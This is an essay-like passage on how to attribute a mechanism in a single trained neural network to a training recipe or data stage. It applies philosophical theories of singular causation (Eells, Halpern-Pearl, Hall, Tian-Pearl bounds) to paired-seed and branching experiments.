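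The point in training at which an outcome counts as settled also depends on the measure. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared image classifiers that had shared the first k epochs (passes through the data). Even when error stays low along the whole path between two such networks, the loss surface can curve more sharply in the middle, and training noise then pushes a network back toward the flatter ends. These curvature barriers persisted at larger values of k than error barriers did.

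None of these experiments tested for a mechanism, and two networks in the same region might still differ in whether they have M. But Frankle and colleagues' procedure allows any way of comparing the copies, so a test for M could replace the blending test. With enough copies at each k, the result would be a probability trajectory.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) comes closer to what Eells's theory needs, because the branches differ by an event. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97. From each of 114 checkpoints, one branch continued as normal while another had its weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters, tripled for 200 steps. Both branches used the same batches in the same order. Truong repeated each pair three times with fresh randomness and measured how much the change altered the error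 on held-out examples. After 500 steps, the repeats agreed closely compared with the differences between checkpoints (a reliability of 0.934, where 1 is perfect), but they agreed less closely at longer horizons. So the effect of an event on one particular network can be stable and measurable, at least over a short stretch and in a very small model.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) branched a much larger model before and after a change in its training data. The model was OLMo-2, an openly released language model with 7 billion parameters, which switched from mostly web text to a curated mixture with more task-focused data. The team did 16 short runs of reinforcement learning with random rewards from each of two checkpoints, the last one before the switch and one from 5 billion tokens after it. Both checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same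 rewards. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 0.6 percentage points on average and the later model's by 4.5. The later model's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so most of its runs must have gained little, and a single branch could have been badly misleading. The experiment shows that the same further training can have very different results before a new data stage and a short way into it. It doesn't give a trajectory for M, because the branches didn't continue the original training and the outcome was accuracy.

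*A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026), a study of the optimizer Muon, uses pairs of branches from one checkpoint to decide which of two settings is better, but not by how much, because single pairs once overestimated an effect about fivefold. Measurements soon after the split exaggerate temporary disturbances, and both branches share the peculiarities of one training history. The study therefore takes all its effect sizes from complete runs with several seeds, which is the right policy for a general claim. A singular claim is about the run with that particular history, so the shared history is not a problem. Temporary disturbances can still distort the result, so the test for M belongs at the end of each branch.

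### Whole recipes have no "before"

A data stage, a drop in the learning rate, and a new term in the objective all begin partway through a run, so p₁ can be estimated by branching from a checkpoint before the change. It can't be estimated this way for the whole recipe, or for parts of it that never change during training, such as the architecture, because these are in force from step zero and there is no earlier network to branch from.

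If the trajectory starts earlier, when the developer was still choosing between R and R′, the rise in M's probability depends on how undecided the developer was. How strongly the recipe contributed to M can't depend on that, so the rise doesn't measure the recipe's contribution. Suppose R yields M with probability 0.70 and R′ with probability 0.40. If the developer was equally likely to pick either, choosing R raises the probability of M from 0.55 to 0.70. If the developer was already 90% sure of picking R, choosing it raises the probability only from 0.67 to 0.70.

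Eells's theory therefore fits "the new data stage produced M in this network" better than it fits "recipe R produced M in this network", because the second claim requires a comparison with what would have happened under R′ from the start.

### Objections to the trajectory theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Eells's probabilities are the natural ones. In Rosen's original story, a golfer slices the ball badly, and it bounces off a tree into the hole. Eells says the ball has a reasonable chance of going in until the club meets it, since the golfer might still hit it squarely. The chance drops when the golfer slices it, then rises higher than it was before the shot, because the ball is now flying toward a fortunately placed tree. Eells concludes that the ball went in because of the slice. But one could just as well say that a ball flying at a tree has almost no chance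 until it has bounced, in which case it went in *despite* the slice. Eells seems to have chosen the probabilities to fit the verdict.

Branching largely answers this worry for training, since the probabilities come from counting branches, but the researcher still has to decide what "shortly after" means. Take a training version of the squirrel, in which M's probability under the old data is 0.25. Only 5% of branches from the first step of the new stage end with M. The first 500 steps of this run happen to favor M, though, and 80% of branches from that point end with it. M therefore formed despite the new data if "shortly after" means one step, but because of it if "shortly after" means 500 steps. Researchers should choose the interval before counting and state it as part of the claim.

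Peressini objects to Eells's requirement that the trajectory jump at the moment of the cause and be flat for a short time on either side. Just before the squirrel touches the ball, the two already have positions and speeds that will lead to the lucky bump. This state is also a cause of the ball's going in, as is the state an instant later, when they are slightly closer, and so on without end. Each of these causes requires its own jump, so the trajectory can't be flat just before contact. Giving each event a separate trajectory would remove the conflict, but under Eells's definitions K and Wₜ are the same for all of them, so the trajectories are the same too.

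Requiring smooth trajectories doesn't work either, because an atom's chance of decaying may stay constant until the instant it decays. Peressini suggests that a cause might show up as a sudden change in the trajectory's slope rather than its height, or that intervals might replace exact probabilities, and thinks the second idea is more promising.

The objection has little force for training, because training happens in steps, so there is a last step before the new data and a first step after it, with nothing in between. Part of the problem remains, because every batch shifts M's probability slightly, and a jump alone therefore doesn't distinguish the new data from an ordinary batch. The size of the jump has to be compared with the usual variation from step to step.

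Igal Kvart's rival theory starts from the state of the world just before an event C and compares the probability of the effect E if C occurs with its probability if C doesn't. This replaces the before-and-after comparison, and we can measure it with two sets of branches from one checkpoint. Kvart then repeats the comparison with later events taken as given. In a well-known example, birth control pills can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. Taking the pill may therefore lower a woman's overall chance of thrombosis. But given that she didn't become pregnant, her chance is higher with the pill than without it. Kvart calls a later event like her not becoming pregnant an *increaser*. C is a cause of E if there is an increaser whose effect no further event cancels or reverses, setting aside events that C itself caused.

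Because of that last clause, Kvart's theory, like Eells's, relies on some prior causal knowledge. Applying it to training also takes a lot of compute. If the later event is the formation of an earlier head that M relies on, the researcher needs branches in which that head formed *without* the new data, and these may be rare.

A harder problem for Eells is *preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Douglas Ehring raised it against the theory in a 1994 paper. Suppose a developer introduces new data and, soon afterwards, a new term in the objective. Each makes M more likely by a different route, but only the route from the new term is completed. M's probability rose when the new data arrived and stayed high until M formed, so on Eells's theory M formed "because of" the data, even though the data contributed nothing to M in the end. Eells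 responds in *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the identity of events* (2002) with a particular conception of events and a substantive thesis about events understood that way. This response relies on more than the probabilities. A researcher with a perfectly measured trajectory would still have to find out which route the network took.

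## Backup causes and counterfactuals in a single run

One can start to find out which route the network from seed 17 took by asking whether it would lack M if the developer had trained it under R′. Lawyers call this the *but-for* test, and a paired-seed experiment is a direct way to apply it. In the 100-seed example, 70 networks trained under R contain M. Under this test, R rather than R′ counts as a cause of M in 35 of them, because those seeds yield no M under R′. R does not count as a cause under this test in the other 35, because those seeds yield M either way.

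Some of those 35 denials may be wrong. A seed may yield M under both recipes because the features that distinguish R from R′ had nothing to do with M, or because those features produced M under R and something else produced it under R′.

### Two rocks and two data sources

Philosophers usually illustrate such cases with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, but there is a 10% chance that he departs from this plan. Billy's throws break the bottle 90% of the time and Suzy's 50% of the time. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and the bottle breaks. Suzy's throw lowered the chance of the bottle breaking from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545, where 0.95 is the chance that at least one rock breaks the bottle if both children throw. Her throw lowered the chance because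 it preempted a more reliable throw by Billy, but it still caused the bottle to break.

Now suppose they throw at the same moment, and Suzy's rock hits while Billy's misses. Billy's throw raised the chance of breakage from 0.50 to 0.95, but it did nothing to the bottle. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls such an event a *fizzler*. Comparing probabilities with and without an event can therefore lead us both to overlook a real cause and to count something as a cause when it wasn't.

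Both errors can occur in training. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps, with text from source A between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and text from source B between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Either source can induce M. In this run, M forms at step 30,000 and stays. The contrast recipe replaces source A with ordinary web text and keeps source B. With the same seed, the network trained under that recipe has no M at step 60,000, but source B induces it by step 70,000. Both finished networks contain M, so by the but-for test source A made no difference. Yet in the original run, M formed while the network was training on source A and was already present when training on source B began.

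Now suppose that A's effect depends on chance. A induces M in only 60% of branches from step 20,000, and when A fails, it leaves the network with a shortcut that makes B less effective.

| Data in the run | Probability that the final network contains M |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0 |

Including A lowered M's probability from 0.90 to 0.68, and including B raised it from 0.60 to 0.68. But M came from A, with no contribution from B.

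Some of these cases have no hidden answer. Hitchcock describes two people who pull on a rope that would break half the time if either pulled alone and breaks three-quarters of the time when both do. If it breaks, it seems wrongheaded to ask whose pull broke it. Two gunmen who each have a 50% chance of hitting a vase give the same probabilities, but if only one bullet hits, the gunman who fired it clearly broke the vase. The two cases differ in what happens between the causes and the effect. Data sources in separate stages are like the gunmen. If a developer mixes A and B in every batch and both push the same weights in the same direction, the two sources are more like the people pulling the rope, and "was it A or B?" may have no answer.

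### Freezing what actually happened

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning an event that in fact brought about a particular effect, that makes use of these intermediate events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition applies to a model made of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Let X be the candidate cause, x its actual value and φ the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

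- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ of X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

The formula in AC2 means that φ would not occur if someone set X to x′ while holding W at its actual values. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so everything that passes that test still counts as a cause. AC3 keeps "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

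The simplest model of the training case has three variables, all equal to 1. A and B represent the presence of each source, M represents the presence of mechanism M in the final network, and the only equation is M = A or B. If A is set to 0, M is still 1 because B is still 1, whether or not B is frozen. A alone therefore fails AC2, and so does B alone. The pair satisfies it, because setting both to 0 makes M 0. Halpern calls each member of such a pair *part of a cause*. He says the same of lightning and an arsonist's match that together start a forest fire when either would have been enough. But A and B played different roles in training, which this three-variable model doesn't capture.

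The remedy is to add variables for when M forms. Early is 1 if M forms before B arrives, and Late is 1 if M forms after B arrives.

| Variable | Equation | Actual run | Set A to 0, freeze Late | Set B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | chosen by the developer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | chosen by the developer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Early | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Late | B and not Early | 0 | 0 (frozen) | 0 |
| M | Early or Late | 1 | 0 | 1 |

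For A, the conditions work out as follows:

1. A = 1 and M = 1 both hold in the actual run, so AC1 is satisfied.
2. Let W contain only Late, whose actual value is 0. Setting A to 0 makes Early 0. Late would normally become 1, but it is frozen at 0, so M becomes 0 and AC2 is satisfied.
3. A is a single variable with no smaller part, so AC3 is satisfied.

A is therefore an actual cause of M. B isn't, because setting B to 0 leaves Early at 1, and M stays at 1 whichever other variables are frozen at their actual values. Freezing Late at 0 gives an odd run in which B arrives, M is missing, and B still fails to induce it. This run doesn't have to be likely, because freezing Late only removes the backup from the comparison. Halpern does the same in the bottle example by freezing the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

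Whether A counts as a cause depends on how the causal model records timing. Suppose one variable with the values "early", "late" and "never" replaces Early and Late. Without A, this variable changes to "late" and M is still present. Freezing it at "early" also keeps M present, so A no longer counts as a cause. Adding only a variable for whether M is present at step 60,000 fails in the same way. The model needs a separate variable for whether M formed during B's stage, because Halpern's definition works only if the actual value of some variable indicates which causal route was taken.

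This gives the modeler considerable power. In the forest fire example, Halpern shows that adding one variable, for a fire started by the match alone, makes the lightning a cause and the match not even part of one. Halpern's defense is that the choice of variables shows what the modeler cares about. That is reasonable for interpreting a question, but less convincing for finding out what happened in a network. Hitchcock's requirement that a model imply no false counterfactuals rules out some bad models, but it doesn't settle how many variables are enough. A sensible rule for training studies would be to define, before looking at the results, a separate variable for each data stage that records whether M formed in it. Checkpoints can then supply the actual values, and further runs with the same seed without A, without B and without either can test the equations.

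### The probabilistic version

Halpern's definition requires that φ *would not* occur in the altered situation. We can't say this if M sometimes forms by chance without either source. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn 2016) requires only that φ would be less *probable*. It uses probabilities of the form P(φ | do(X = x)), the probability φ would have if someone intervened to set X to x. This can differ from the probability of φ when X is observed to be x, as with the barometer and the storm.

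Fenton-Glynn starts from an earlier version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which sorts the variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables along the route from X to the effect, and W contains the rest. For an alternative value x′ and a setting w′ of W, let

q = P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′))

be the probability of φ without the cause. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if both occurred, X is minimal, and some choice of groups, x′ and w′ makes

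P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′, Z′ = z\*)) > q

true for every subset Z′ of Z, including the empty one. Here z\* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′. The values w′ don't have to be actual ones, so the definition needs another way to exclude fizzlers. The condition on Z′ does this by requiring that each stage of the route, as it actually went, leave φ more probable than it would have been without X.

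In the training case with chance, we can test whether A is a cause of M by holding B at 1 and Late at 0. With A present, the probability of M is 0.6, or 1 if Early is also set to its actual value. With A absent, the probability is 0. The inequality holds throughout, so A is a cause of M even though it lowered M's overall probability.

B fails the inequality under every choice of W. With A held at 1 and Early at 0, B raises M's probability from 0 to 0.2, but its route to M runs through Late, which was actually 0. When Late is also held at 0, M's probability given B drops to 0, so the inequality fails. Fenton-Glynn's example has the same structure. Two mafia bosses each order a gunman to kill a police chief. One order causes the death although it lowers the chance of it from 0.81 to 0.531, while the other raises the chance from 0.45 to 0.531 but does not cause the death.

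A run is deterministic once its seed is fixed, so Halpern's version is enough for a researcher who can rerun that seed. The probabilistic version is for researchers who have only probabilities from branches or other seeds.

### When "same seed, different recipe" makes sense

All of this assumes that the question of what would have happened under the other recipe has an answer. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* adopts a rule for finding such answers: change the state of the world at the time of the cause just enough to remove the cause, then let the laws of nature run forward. A developer can carry out this procedure, which historians can only imagine. The state is a checkpoint together with the remaining data, and the training procedure corresponds to the laws. To remove A, the developer loads the checkpoint from step 20,000, replaces A with web text, and continues the run.

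Replacing a data source or changing the learning rate doesn't change the architecture, so both recipes can start from the same initial weights. But if the developer deletes A without replacing it, B arrives 20,000 steps sooner. Shuffling the smaller dataset with the same seed may also change the order of the remaining examples, and any difference in M might come from the new order. "Same seed" should therefore mean the same initial weights and the same positions for all the examples that the two recipes share, and the claim should specify what the model trains on in place of A.

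Changing the model's width is different, because the question of what a particular network would have been like at another width has no answer. Suppose someone claims that making the layers 1,024 units wide rather than 512 produced M in the network from seed 17. Seed 17 generates initial weights at either width, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out in a footnote that one seed's initializations at different model sizes have "no meaningful relation" to each other, although researchers routinely fix the seed when they compare sizes. The narrow network from seed 17 is therefore no more a counterpart of the wide one than the narrow network from seed 18 is.

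One could create a correspondence, for instance by initializing the narrow network with a subset of the wide network's initial weights. But there are many possible subsets, and M might appear with some and not with others, in which case the answer would depend on which subset was chosen.

If R and R′ differed in width in the 100-seed example, the totals of 70 and 40 would still be meaningful, but the four inner cells would not, because shuffling the seed labels for R or R′ alone would change all four without changing any fact about training.

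One can still make the weaker claim that the extra width made M more likely in this network. In David Lewis's probabilistic theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less probable without the cause. Even if there is no fact about whether M would have formed in "the" narrow version of this network, there may be a fact about how probable M is in a narrow network with fresh initial weights. But making M more likely isn't enough to show that the width produced M, because Billy's throw also made breakage more likely and didn't cause it.

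### Would M somewhere else be the same M?

So far, M has counted as the same effect whether it formed at step 30,000 or at step 70,000. A defender of the but-for test could reject this and argue that A passes the test after all, because without A, the particular M that formed at that step and in those attention heads would not exist.

Hall considers this strategy for the bottle and rejects it. A gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock changes exactly how the bottle breaks, but we don't usually count it as a cause of the breaking. A real cause may also make no difference even to the details. In a case Hall credits to Steve Yablo, Billy throws a "Smart Rock" that would have broken the bottle at the same moment and in the same way if Suzy's throw had been slightly off. Her throw still breaks the bottle. A training counterpart would be a script that checks for M at step 30,000 and, if M is missing,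 writes in the weights that A would have produced. The script finds M and does nothing. A makes no difference to when, where or how M appears, even though A produced M.

The problem illustrated by the gust of wind is more serious in practice. Almost every batch alters the final weights a little, and Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start can send a network to a different region. If we define the effect as M with exactly these weights in these heads, nearly every batch passes the but-for test, so the test no longer singles out A.

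An effect can also be described too broadly. Hitchcock's example is Barney, who smokes, spends a lot of time in the sun, and gets skin cancer. Smoking raised the probability that Barney would get *some* cancer, but it didn't cause this one. Similarly, if M covers both a general copying circuit and the memorization of common phrases, we could wrongly count data that promotes only memorization as a cause of the copying circuit.

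In a claim that a training recipe produced a mechanism M, the test that defines M should also determine what counts as the same effect. Induction heads are identified only by what they do, so an induction circuit that forms later or in other heads is still the same effect. When and where the circuit formed are separate effects, and a claim about either should state the alternative time or location.

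Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss Jonathan Bennett's well-known puzzle about timing. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but Bennett thought it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl give the fire variable three values (no fire, fire in May, fire in June). In their model, the rain didn't cause the fire, but it did cause the fire to occur in June rather than May. Formally, they replace ¬φ in AC2 with a specific alternative φ′. The corresponding claim about the training case is that A, rather than web text, caused M to form by step 30,000 rather than by step 70,000. This claim passes the plain but-for test without holding anything fixed.

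The definition must also specify the contrast on the side of the cause, because AC2 requires only that *some* x′ remove the effect. As Fenton-Glynn points out for contrastive claims in general, testing "R rather than R′" requires setting x′ to R′. For example, a developer who trained on A twice may find that two passes rather than none produced M, but that two rather than one made no difference.

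### Dependence and production

The June fire would not have happened without the April rain, but it seems wrong to say that the rain brought the fire about. Suzy's throw did bring about the breaking of the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two different relations. One event *depends* on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and one event *produces* another if it helps to generate the other or bring it about.

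Hall's main argument uses a case of *double prevention*, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented another. Suzy is now a bomber pilot, and Billy is her escort. Hundreds of miles away from her, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no continuous chain of events connects the two. Hall takes such a chain to be typical of production, at least when there is no action at a distance. Production is also transitive (if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C), and only the process itself and the laws determine whether it holds, not what else happens nearby. Dependence has none of these features, but unlike production, it allows absences to be causes.

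The two relations come apart in training as well.

| Candidate cause | Does M depend on it? | Did it help produce M? |
|---|---|---|
| A, with no backup | Yes | Yes |
| A, with B as a backup | No | Yes |
| B, arriving after M has formed | No | No |
| Leaving out text that would have overwritten M | Yes | No |

The last row matters because many recipe changes leave something out. Filtering a dataset or removing its duplicates can determine whether the network has M. On Hall's view, though, an absence can't produce anything, so the remaining text produced M. "Removing duplicates produced this mechanism" can then be true only as a claim about dependence.

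The row for B assumes that M would have lasted without B. If M would otherwise fade when training moves on to other text, and B keeps it in use, then M's presence in the final network depends on B even though its formation doesn't. Studies that examine only finished networks can't distinguish an effect on M's formation from an effect on its persistence.

Hall suggests testing for production by finding a matching process in simpler surroundings. If Billy stays at home, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw. Her rock's flight is the same when Billy throws too, so her throw must also be a cause in that case. Hall admits that the two flights never match perfectly, if only because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on hers. Training can avoid this problem. With reproducible hardware and software, a run with the same seed but without B matches the actual run exactly until step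 60,000, and M forms at step 30,000 in both. If removing A from the run without B leaves a network with no M, then A produced M in that run, and so in the actual run too. This works only because B enters after M forms. If the developer mixed B in from the start, no part of the run without B would match the actual run.

"The recipe produced M in this network" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. A developer who wants to get rid of M needs to know about dependence, because removing A won't help if B would then produce M. Someone who wants to know how this network acquired M is asking about production. Hall thinks production is the more central notion of causation, but it is harder to define, and his analysis of it is only speculative. The but-for test and the probability of necessity, which is based on it, measure only dependence.

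### Is there anything to define?

Some philosophers doubt that the search for a definition of actual causation will succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no analysis is widely thought to match all our intuitions about invented cases, and that these intuitions may not be consistent. In 2010, Clark Glymour and colleagues argued at length against the usual method, partly because philosophers build their definitions on a few small stories, while the number of possible cases grows enormously as variables are added. With five yes-or-no causes and a yes-or-no effect, there are 2³² possible rules connecting them, or more than four billion.

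One of their examples, which Halpern discusses, has five voters choosing between staying by a campfire and going on a round-up. If voters 1 and 2 agree, their choice wins. If voters 2 to 5 all agree against voter 1, voter 1's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. Voters 1 and 2 choose the round-up and the other three choose the campfire, so the round-up wins.

Halpern's definitions of causation disagree about which votes caused the round-up to win. If voter 1 had switched, the majority rule would have applied and the campfire would have won. If voter 2 had switched, voter 1 would have been the only one voting for the round-up, but it would still have won. With variables only for the votes and the outcome, Halpern's modified definition counts only voter 1 as a cause. The earlier versions count all five voters, including the three who voted for the campfire. Halpern's intuition is that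 voters 1 and 2 are both causes, and the modified definition gives this result once the model has extra variables for which part of the rule decided the outcome.

Here the variables were added to match an intuition that came first, which is what a sceptic would object to, even if Halpern can reply that the richer model is better. Halpern also concedes that no one can convincingly show that a definition is right, only that it is useful.

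The sceptics seem right that no definition of causation is trusted enough to settle a disputed case about a network. This limits training research less than it might seem to, because the dispute is about the definition rather than what happens in the runs. In the A/B case, everyone can agree that M formed while the network was training on A, that without A it would have formed during B, and that without either it would not have formed at all. A researcher who reports those three facts gives readers what they need to apply whichever definition they prefer. Readers would lack some of this if the report said only that "A caused M", which omits the backup, or only that M would have appeared anyway, which omits that M formed during training on A.

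## From rates across seeds to one network

Learning facts of that kind requires rerunning the same seed, which researchers seldom do. Suppose a researcher knows only that R yields M in 70 of 100 runs and R′ yields it in 40 of 100, and has one network, trained with R from seed 17, that contains M. The researcher might infer that R, rather than R′, produced the mechanism in that network. Philosophers disagree about how general and singular causal claims are related, so we should check whether any of their views would allow this inference.

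### Four views of how the levels relate

Seed 23 is one of the 35 seeds that yield M under both recipes. Suppose that M forms there in the same way both times, through features that R and R′ share, so that no backup causes are involved. R tends to produce M, the developer used R, and M appeared, but the difference between R and R′ did not contribute to M's appearance.

In *Singular and General Causal Relations*, Glennan (2011) uses the term *generalists* for those who think that general facts make singular claims true. On this view, heat melted the butter in Glennan's kitchen last night because butter always melts when it gets hot enough. The idea comes from Hume, who defined a cause as something followed by something else, where things like the second always follow things like the first. In *The Mishap of Reichenbach Fall*, Hitchcock (1995) calls this the Humean strategy and notes that Donald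 Davidson held a version of it in which every case of singular causation must fall under some law, but nobody has to know which one.

The plain version gives the wrong verdict on seed 23. "Runs of R end with M" has 30 exceptions in 100, so it can't make any singular claim true. "Runs of R from seed 23 end with M" has no exceptions, so R counts as a cause by Hume's definition. But runs of R′ from seed 23 also end with M, as with the hexed salt. A generalist could require the law to include the contrast, such as "seeds with these initial weights and this data order yield M under R but not under R′". No such law covers seed 23, so this version correctly implies that R isn't a cause of M there. But such a law applies to little more than one seed, and the rates of 0.70 and 0.40 play no part in the verdict.

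*Singularists* hold the reverse, that singular causal claims explain general ones. Hausman (2010) argues in *Causal Generalizations and Agency* that causes and effects are events, that properties aren't events, and that claims about types therefore generalize about the causal relations among individual cases. Glennan agrees, and says the general claim that heating butter causes it to melt is true only because heating does so in most or all individual cases. Seed 23 doesn't count against this view, because other seeds make the general claim true. In the 100-seed example, these are the 35 seeds that gain M, which outnumber the 5 that lose it.

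General claims without instances, such as the one about drinking plutonium, seem harder for singularists to explain. Glennan replies to a similar example that the claim is about what would happen to each person who swallowed the substance. This reply suits training well, because the recipe and seed determine the outcome even if nobody runs the training.

Eells and Sober think these are two separate relations. Sober adds a formal difference: causation between properties is not transitive in general, while nobody has made a plausible case that causation between events isn't. For them, the general claim is true in seed 23 and the singular claim is false. Hitchcock distinguishes *actual causation* from a *causal tendency* but expects the two to be closely connected, which Eells and Sober do not. R tends to produce M, but that tendency did not produce M in seed 23. Likewise, the gunman who misses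 the vase gives us no reason to withdraw the claim that shooting at vases tends to shatter them. Hitchcock says that to find out which shot shattered the vase, we look for a marker in the case itself, such as a bullet's path or, in a patient with cancer, the type of cancer.

So once the generalist has repaired Hume's definition, all four views allow R to have a tendency to produce M without having produced M in seed 23. Which level is more basic is a substantive metaphysical question, and the singularists seem to have the better account of deterministic training runs, but the answer doesn't affect what a researcher may infer about seed 17. On all four views, inferring "R produced M here" from "R tends to produce M" requires further evidence.

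### How strongly a tendency supports a single case

People who want to explain Harry's heart attack collect facts about what causes heart attacks in general. Sober asks why they do this if general and singular causation are separate relations. Sober and Papineau answer that general facts are evidence about the single case. Sober's *Connecting Principle* holds that if C and E both occurred, the support for "this C caused this E" equals the strength of C as a cause of E in the population, measured by the average difference C makes to E's probability. For seed 17, the support is 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1.

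Sober mostly uses the principle to rank rival causes, such as smoking and cholesterol, and support is not a probability here. The principle has a serious defect as a measure of confidence in a single claim, because it does not account for how common M is without R, which we need to know when a network already has M. Suppose another pair of recipes yields M in 30% and 0% of runs. The difference is again 0.30, so the support is the same. But M never appears under the contrast recipe, so *every* network with M would have lacked it under that recipe.

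### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl defined three quantities in 1999 that do take this into account. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out what data can reveal about them. For recipes, they are:

- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that M would have been absent under R′, given that the developer used R and M appeared.
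- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that M would have appeared under R, given that the developer used R′ and M did not appear.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the probability that a seed yields M under R and lacks it under R′.

The probability of necessity (PN) is the relevant quantity for a network that was trained with R and contains M, such as the one from seed 17. If a developer's network was trained with R′ and lacks M, the probability of sufficiency (PS) addresses whether R would have produced it. Tian and Pearl associate necessity with singular causation because necessity concerns an event that has happened. They associate sufficiency with the general tendency of one type of event to produce another.

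Write a for P(M | R) and b for P(M | R′). If chance decides which runs get which recipe, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, a − b) ≤ PNS ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

Dividing all three parts by a gives the bounds on PN, and dividing by 1 − b gives the bounds on PS. With a = 0.70 and b = 0.40, PNS lies between 0.30 and 0.60, PN between 0.43 and 0.86, and PS between 0.50 and 1.

These limits come from how the 70 seeds that yield M under R can overlap with the 40 that yield it under R′. The two sets share at most 40 seeds, and at least 10 because there are only 100 seeds in all.

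| Overlap | M under both | R only | R′ only | Neither | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| In the 100-seed example | 35 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 35/70 = 0.50 |
| Smallest possible | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

Every row has the same totals of 70 and 40, so someone who knows only the totals can't tell the rows apart. More runs would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but wouldn't narrow the bounds. Tian and Pearl show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without other kinds of data or further assumptions.

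A common assumption, which Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*, is that the cause never prevents the effect. If R never removes M from a seed that would have had it under R′, the top row is the only possibility, and PN is exactly (a − b)/a = 0.43. The assumption is natural for poisons but risky for training recipes, because a change to the data or the learning rate alters the whole course of training, and it would be surprising if that never prevented a mechanism in any seed. In the 100-seed example, R removes M from five seeds, so anyone who assumed monotonicity would underestimate PN.

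The bounds also depend on random assignment. Tian and Pearl give the invented example of a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a certain drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die on the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it, so the drug looks nearly harmless. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and the death rates are 2 per 1,000 among those who take it and 28 per 1,000 among those who don't. Non-users who die therefore make up 14 per 1,000 of all patients. In the trial, the share of patients who die without the drug is also 14 per 1,000, so the non-users who die account for every patient who would die without it. The users who died would therefore have survived without the drug. PN for Mr. A is 1, not the 0.125 one would estimate from the trial's rates alone.

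A developer might also always try R′ first and switch to R only when M fails to appear. Every network trained under R that has M would then have lacked M under R′, so its PN is 1, whatever the rates in a randomized comparison. Applying those rates to a particular network therefore requires knowing how R was chosen for it.

### Causes without names

The lower bound on PNS already yields singular claims, but it doesn't identify any of the seeds they apply to. If R yields M in 70 of the 100 seeds and R′ does in 40, then at least 30 seeds yield M under R and not under R′. In each of these, M depends on the developer having used R.

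Many supporters of evidence-based medicine doubt that anyone can establish what a treatment did for a particular patient, and trust randomized trials instead. In *Single Case Causes*, Cartwright (2015) points out that a positive trial is also a result about individuals. It shows that the treatment caused an improvement in at least some of the people who received it, although we don't know which ones. Cartwright calls such results *anonymous* singular claims.

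In *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, Cartwright warns against inferring that a treatment cured a particular patient because it cured "some members of the group", since that patient's illness may have gone away on its own. Similarly, R produces M in some seeds of the population that seed 23 belongs to, but not in seed 23 itself.

Equal rates can be just as misleading. If both recipes yielded M in 40 of 100 seeds, PN could be anything from 0 to 1, because the two sets of 40 seeds might be identical or might not overlap at all. Cartwright points out that a cause with no measurable effect on the overall rate may still have a profound effect on many individuals.

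The reverse inference, from one network to a tendency, is also weak but not worthless. If R rather than R′ produced M in seed 17, then R does so in at least one seed, but nothing follows about the average. Now suppose a researcher picks one seed at random, trains it under both recipes, and finds M under R only. The chance of this is 35% in the 100-seed example and would be 5% in a mirror-image population, where R′ has the advantage that R has here. The result is therefore seven times as likely in the actual population as in its mirror image. This is respectable evidence about the direction of the effect but very weak evidence about its size. It also depends on random selection, because a researcher who went looking for a seed in which R made the difference would find one in either population.

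### Running the same seed twice

The paired outcomes show which row of the overlap table is correct. Of the 70 seeds with M under R, 35 lack it under R′, so PN is 35/70 = 0.50. Of the 60 seeds that lack M under R′, 35 have it under R, so PS is 35/60, or about 0.58. We don't need to assume monotonicity, because we can directly count the five seeds that lose M under R.

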